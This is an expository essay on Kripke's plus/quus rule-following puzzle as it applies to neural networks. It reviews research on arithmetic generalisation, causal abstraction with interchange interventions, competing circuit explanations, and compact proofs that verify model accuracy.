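Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit quus equally well, since quus matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. They now answer 68 + 57 with 125, whereas quus gives 5, but their past sums don't show which rule they were following before. A record with larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not one with a higher limit.

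Kripke accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but he asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition rather than quus by "plus" all along.

### From past sums to training data

Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models. The training sums take the place of the person's past sums, and a test on longer numbers adds only a finite number of cases. Perfect scores on numbers of up to 100 digits would still fit a rule that stops matching addition at 101 digits.

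Whether a test can show which algorithm a network runs is a practical concern. Fine-tuned language models often fail on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training. Papazov and colleagues also constructed a false rule that matches all of their training recordings.

Barman and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a model can state a rule in general form and then apply it. In one of their tests, a model reads that Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, and that she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It has to write the formula (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a new problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the new problems directly, and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%.

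This test separates two models that ordinary accuracy would not. It still can't settle the sceptic's objection, since it too has a finite number of cases. It also doesn't distinguish a failure to learn the rule from a failure to do the arithmetic. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them successfully, but only 90 when the researchers extended the range of the numbers.

### Dispositions, biases and simplicity

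One reply to the sceptic appeals to dispositions. A network's weights determine how it would answer sums that nobody has given it, so there is a fact about whether it would answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57. Barman and colleagues object that we then have to find out whether the network is disposed to compute plus or quus. Running it on 68 + 57 shows its answer to that sum, but leaves infinitely many others untested.

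Another reply is that learners have inductive biases, which make them favour some rules over others that fit the same examples. Barman and colleagues agree that biases matter, and attribute most of Qwen3-0.6B's improvement with Abacus-style position codes to one such bias. But even if a design favours the right rule, a particular network may not have learned it.

Simplicity is one such bias. Quus needs an extra condition, so a learner that prefers simple rules should choose addition. Papazov and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since training usually found the correct rule rather than the slightly more complicated false one. However, a rule's simplicity depends on the parts available. For a circuit with room for ten digits, a rule that drops any eleventh digit is simpler than addition with no digit limit.

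According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own answer is that a community settles which answers are correct by continuing to correct its members. A model in a test, by contrast, is checked only against a fixed list of past judgments. Even a community's corrections establish only which answers are right, not what produces them.

Dawes and colleagues offer a mathematical answer. In their view, the correct way to continue follows from the construction of place value, which rests on axioms such as associativity. Quus breaks that axiom:

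```
(50 quus 10) quus 3   =  60 quus 3   =  5
50 quus (10 quus 3)   =  50 quus 13  =  63
```

Dawes and colleagues require addition to be associative and the numerals to behave exactly like the integers, which never wrap around to zero. The second requirement is needed because addition modulo a trillion is also associative and agrees with ordinary addition whenever the total is below a trillion.

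They say that axioms make our assumptions explicit "without necessarily offering a solution" to Kripke's problem. The sceptic can still ask what makes an axiom apply to numbers that nobody has considered. Also, although the axioms define the right answers, they don't show that a network will give them.

### Does looking inside help?

Researchers who can examine a network's weights have more evidence than its past answers. A network that followed quus would need some part that responds to numbers of 57 or more and overrides the usual sum. If researchers can account for everything that affects the answer and find no such part, they have good reason to think the network doesn't follow quus.

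But a mechanism has limits too. The 36-parameter adder from the AdderBoard contest, for example, would go wrong on totals too long for its numerical precision. We can describe it as an adder that runs out of precision, or as a device that perfectly computes a different function, which matches addition on shorter totals. Its weights fit both descriptions. Similarly, missing a carry once in a million sums is an error only if we assume that the network is supposed to add.

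Researchers usually ask the narrower question of which intermediate quantities a network uses to produce its answers within a stated range of inputs. Experiments on the network can provide evidence about that, but they cannot show what the network is supposed to do.

### Swapping a carry

Since a network may ignore a carry that probes can read, causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe its central idea: a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's internal states has the same effect as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. For two-digit addition by columns, the variables of 27 + 35 are:

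```
units digit:       (7 + 5) mod 10  =  2
carry:             1, because 7 + 5 is at least 10
tens and above:    2 + 3 + carry   =  6
answer:            62
```

To test this, a researcher takes the carry from one sum (the source) and puts it into another (the base). The column method predicts the following answers:

| Base | Source | Carry from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 35 = 62 | 41 + 52 = 93 | 0 | 52 |
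| 41 + 52 = 93 | 27 + 35 = 62 | 1 | 103 |
| 27 + 35 = 62 | 18 + 46 = 64 | 1 | 62 |

In the first two rows, the predicted answer is wrong for both sums. The third row is a check in which the carries are equal, so the swap should change nothing. A network that combines a rough size with an exact last digit has no carry to swap, so it should fail this test even if it adds perfectly.

The carry may not have a neuron of its own, so the researcher needs an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the carry:

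1. Apply the map to the activations from both sums.
2. Replace the carry numbers of the base with those of the source.
3. Reverse the map, put the result back into the network and let it finish.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Distributed alignment search trains a linear map to maximize this share while keeping the network's weights fixed. Dalton used this method to look for carries in Olmo-3-7B, with little success.

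### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The theorem needs a few other assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
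- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

This is because a complicated enough map can do the task itself. Every sum produces different activations, so the map can identify 27 + 35 from its activations. When a researcher swaps in a carry of 0, the map can convert the result into whatever activations make the network print 52. The swap then succeeds no matter how the network normally adds.

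Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swapping this variable worked perfectly in untrained models of every size, even though they could not do the task at all.

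In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, the choice of map changed the conclusion about where the variables were. The swaps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third with linear maps, but almost perfectly in all three layers with nonlinear maps. One proposed algorithm for this task stayed near 50% with every map. By the theorem, a perfect map exists, so the trained maps are less powerful than those in the proof.

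### Many explanations for one network

Even without complicated maps, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. (This is the same as addition modulo 2.)

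There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either case.

The researchers first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label its neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons in which swaps always had the predicted effect. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

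Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. An adder has far more inputs, and its carries affect several digits, so testing one should rule out more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. A perfect circuit or a perfect set of swaps therefore shows that an explanation is possible, but researchers need other evidence to show that it is the only one.

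### Narrower maps, new inputs and rival explanations

Researchers may not always need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it lets researchers predict and control a network's behaviour, even if other explanations do so equally well. They doubt that researchers who want a single explanation can settle on one by choosing the simplest, since it seems arbitrary to reject an account for using one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests, which would also have to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

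The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which can do much less computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the largest Pythia model, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while a powerful nonlinear map succeeded from the start. They find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map may also miss a carry that the network stores in a nonlinear form, which could be one reason for Dalton's low scores.

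Another check is to test a map on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did poorly when all the names were new. Researchers could test a map for carries in a similar way, for example by training it on sums without the digit 7 and then using it on sums that contain 7s. A map that had only learned to recognise particular sums should fail.

Researchers can also put rival explanations through the same test. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* does this with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both lengths to a common unit, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately. The researchers tested how well each explanation predicted the strength of Qwen3-4B's preference for one answer over the other. The table gives the share of variation explained,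 where 1 is perfect:

| Information used to predict the preference | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Close comparisons, where the lengths differ by a factor of less than about 1.6, best distinguish the explanations. The researchers also swapped activations in the model. In every layer they reported, swapping the number difference and the unit difference changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping the two converted lengths.

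They conclude that the model relies on heuristics, but note that other mechanisms remain possible. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from the table's first row, where knowing only which number and which unit are larger best predicts the model's preferences. The swaps give less support because they used exact differences on a logarithmic scale. A model that added those two differences would always get the right answer, so it would have an exact algorithm without converting the units.

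### Grading an explanation by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of a network by using them to prove that the network is accurate. A program calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter calculation that still guarantees a high accuracy.

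They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Three of their proofs show the trade-off:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
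| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because these networks have a simple structure. For example, if the network is right whenever 60 appears with only 12s and 30s, and whenever it appears with only 45s and 30s, then it must also be right on the input 60, 12, 45, 30. The shortest proof relies most on the explanation, which leaves out small effects in the real network. The proof has to assume that these effects combine in the worst possible way, so its guarantee is lower. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle in larger networks, where small errors can build up from layer to layer. Yip and colleagues had a similar difficulty with modular addition.

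Proofs can also distinguish between explanations that other tests do not. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks in terms of matrix multiplication, while a rival account explained them in terms of cosets. Proponents of the coset account had supported it with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the results still favored it.

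Wu and colleagues found that each earlier explanation described a real property of the neurons but not how the neurons work together. Their explanation combines the two properties. They used it to prove that 45 of 100 networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. They also found that in many of the networks where their proof failed, the weights differed from their explanation.

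A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof is only weak evidence against it, since the proof may have failed because of its worst-case assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can use this method to grade explanations from any source on accuracy and simplicity.

Proofs also remove part of Kripke's problem, because they cover every input in a stated range, not just a sample. A ten-digit adder has 10²⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test individually. If it used the column method, a proof could check about 200 cases for each of the ten columns and then show that nothing else in the network changes the answer. This would rule out any quus-like break within ten digits, but not in longer numbers.

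### Rival hypotheses and levels of description

"Heuristics" and "algorithm" are rival explanations when they predict different results for the same sum or intervention. For example, on 5555 + 4446, a rule that uses only the three columns to the right gives 0001, while a method that resolves every carry gives 10001, so at most one of them can describe a given network. Researchers can also test for differences between clock and pizza networks.

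"Algorithm" and "heuristic" can also describe the same mechanism at different levels. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron is a heuristic because it favours a broad range of answers, but together the neurons approximate the clock score. The description of the whole layer follows from that of its neurons, so no experiment could support one description over the other.

Méloux and colleagues similarly count two explanations as conflicting only if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. Their many explanations of the XOR network do conflict in this sense, because they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms or different locations.

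Some disagreements arise because researchers define "heuristic" differently. Nikankin and colleagues identify heuristics by the patterns that activate individual neurons. The quantity-comparison study calls a cue a heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. By that standard, the carry in long addition is also a heuristic, because the carry alone doesn't determine the sum. To make the label testable, researchers also have to specify how the cues combine and for which inputs the combination gives the right answer.
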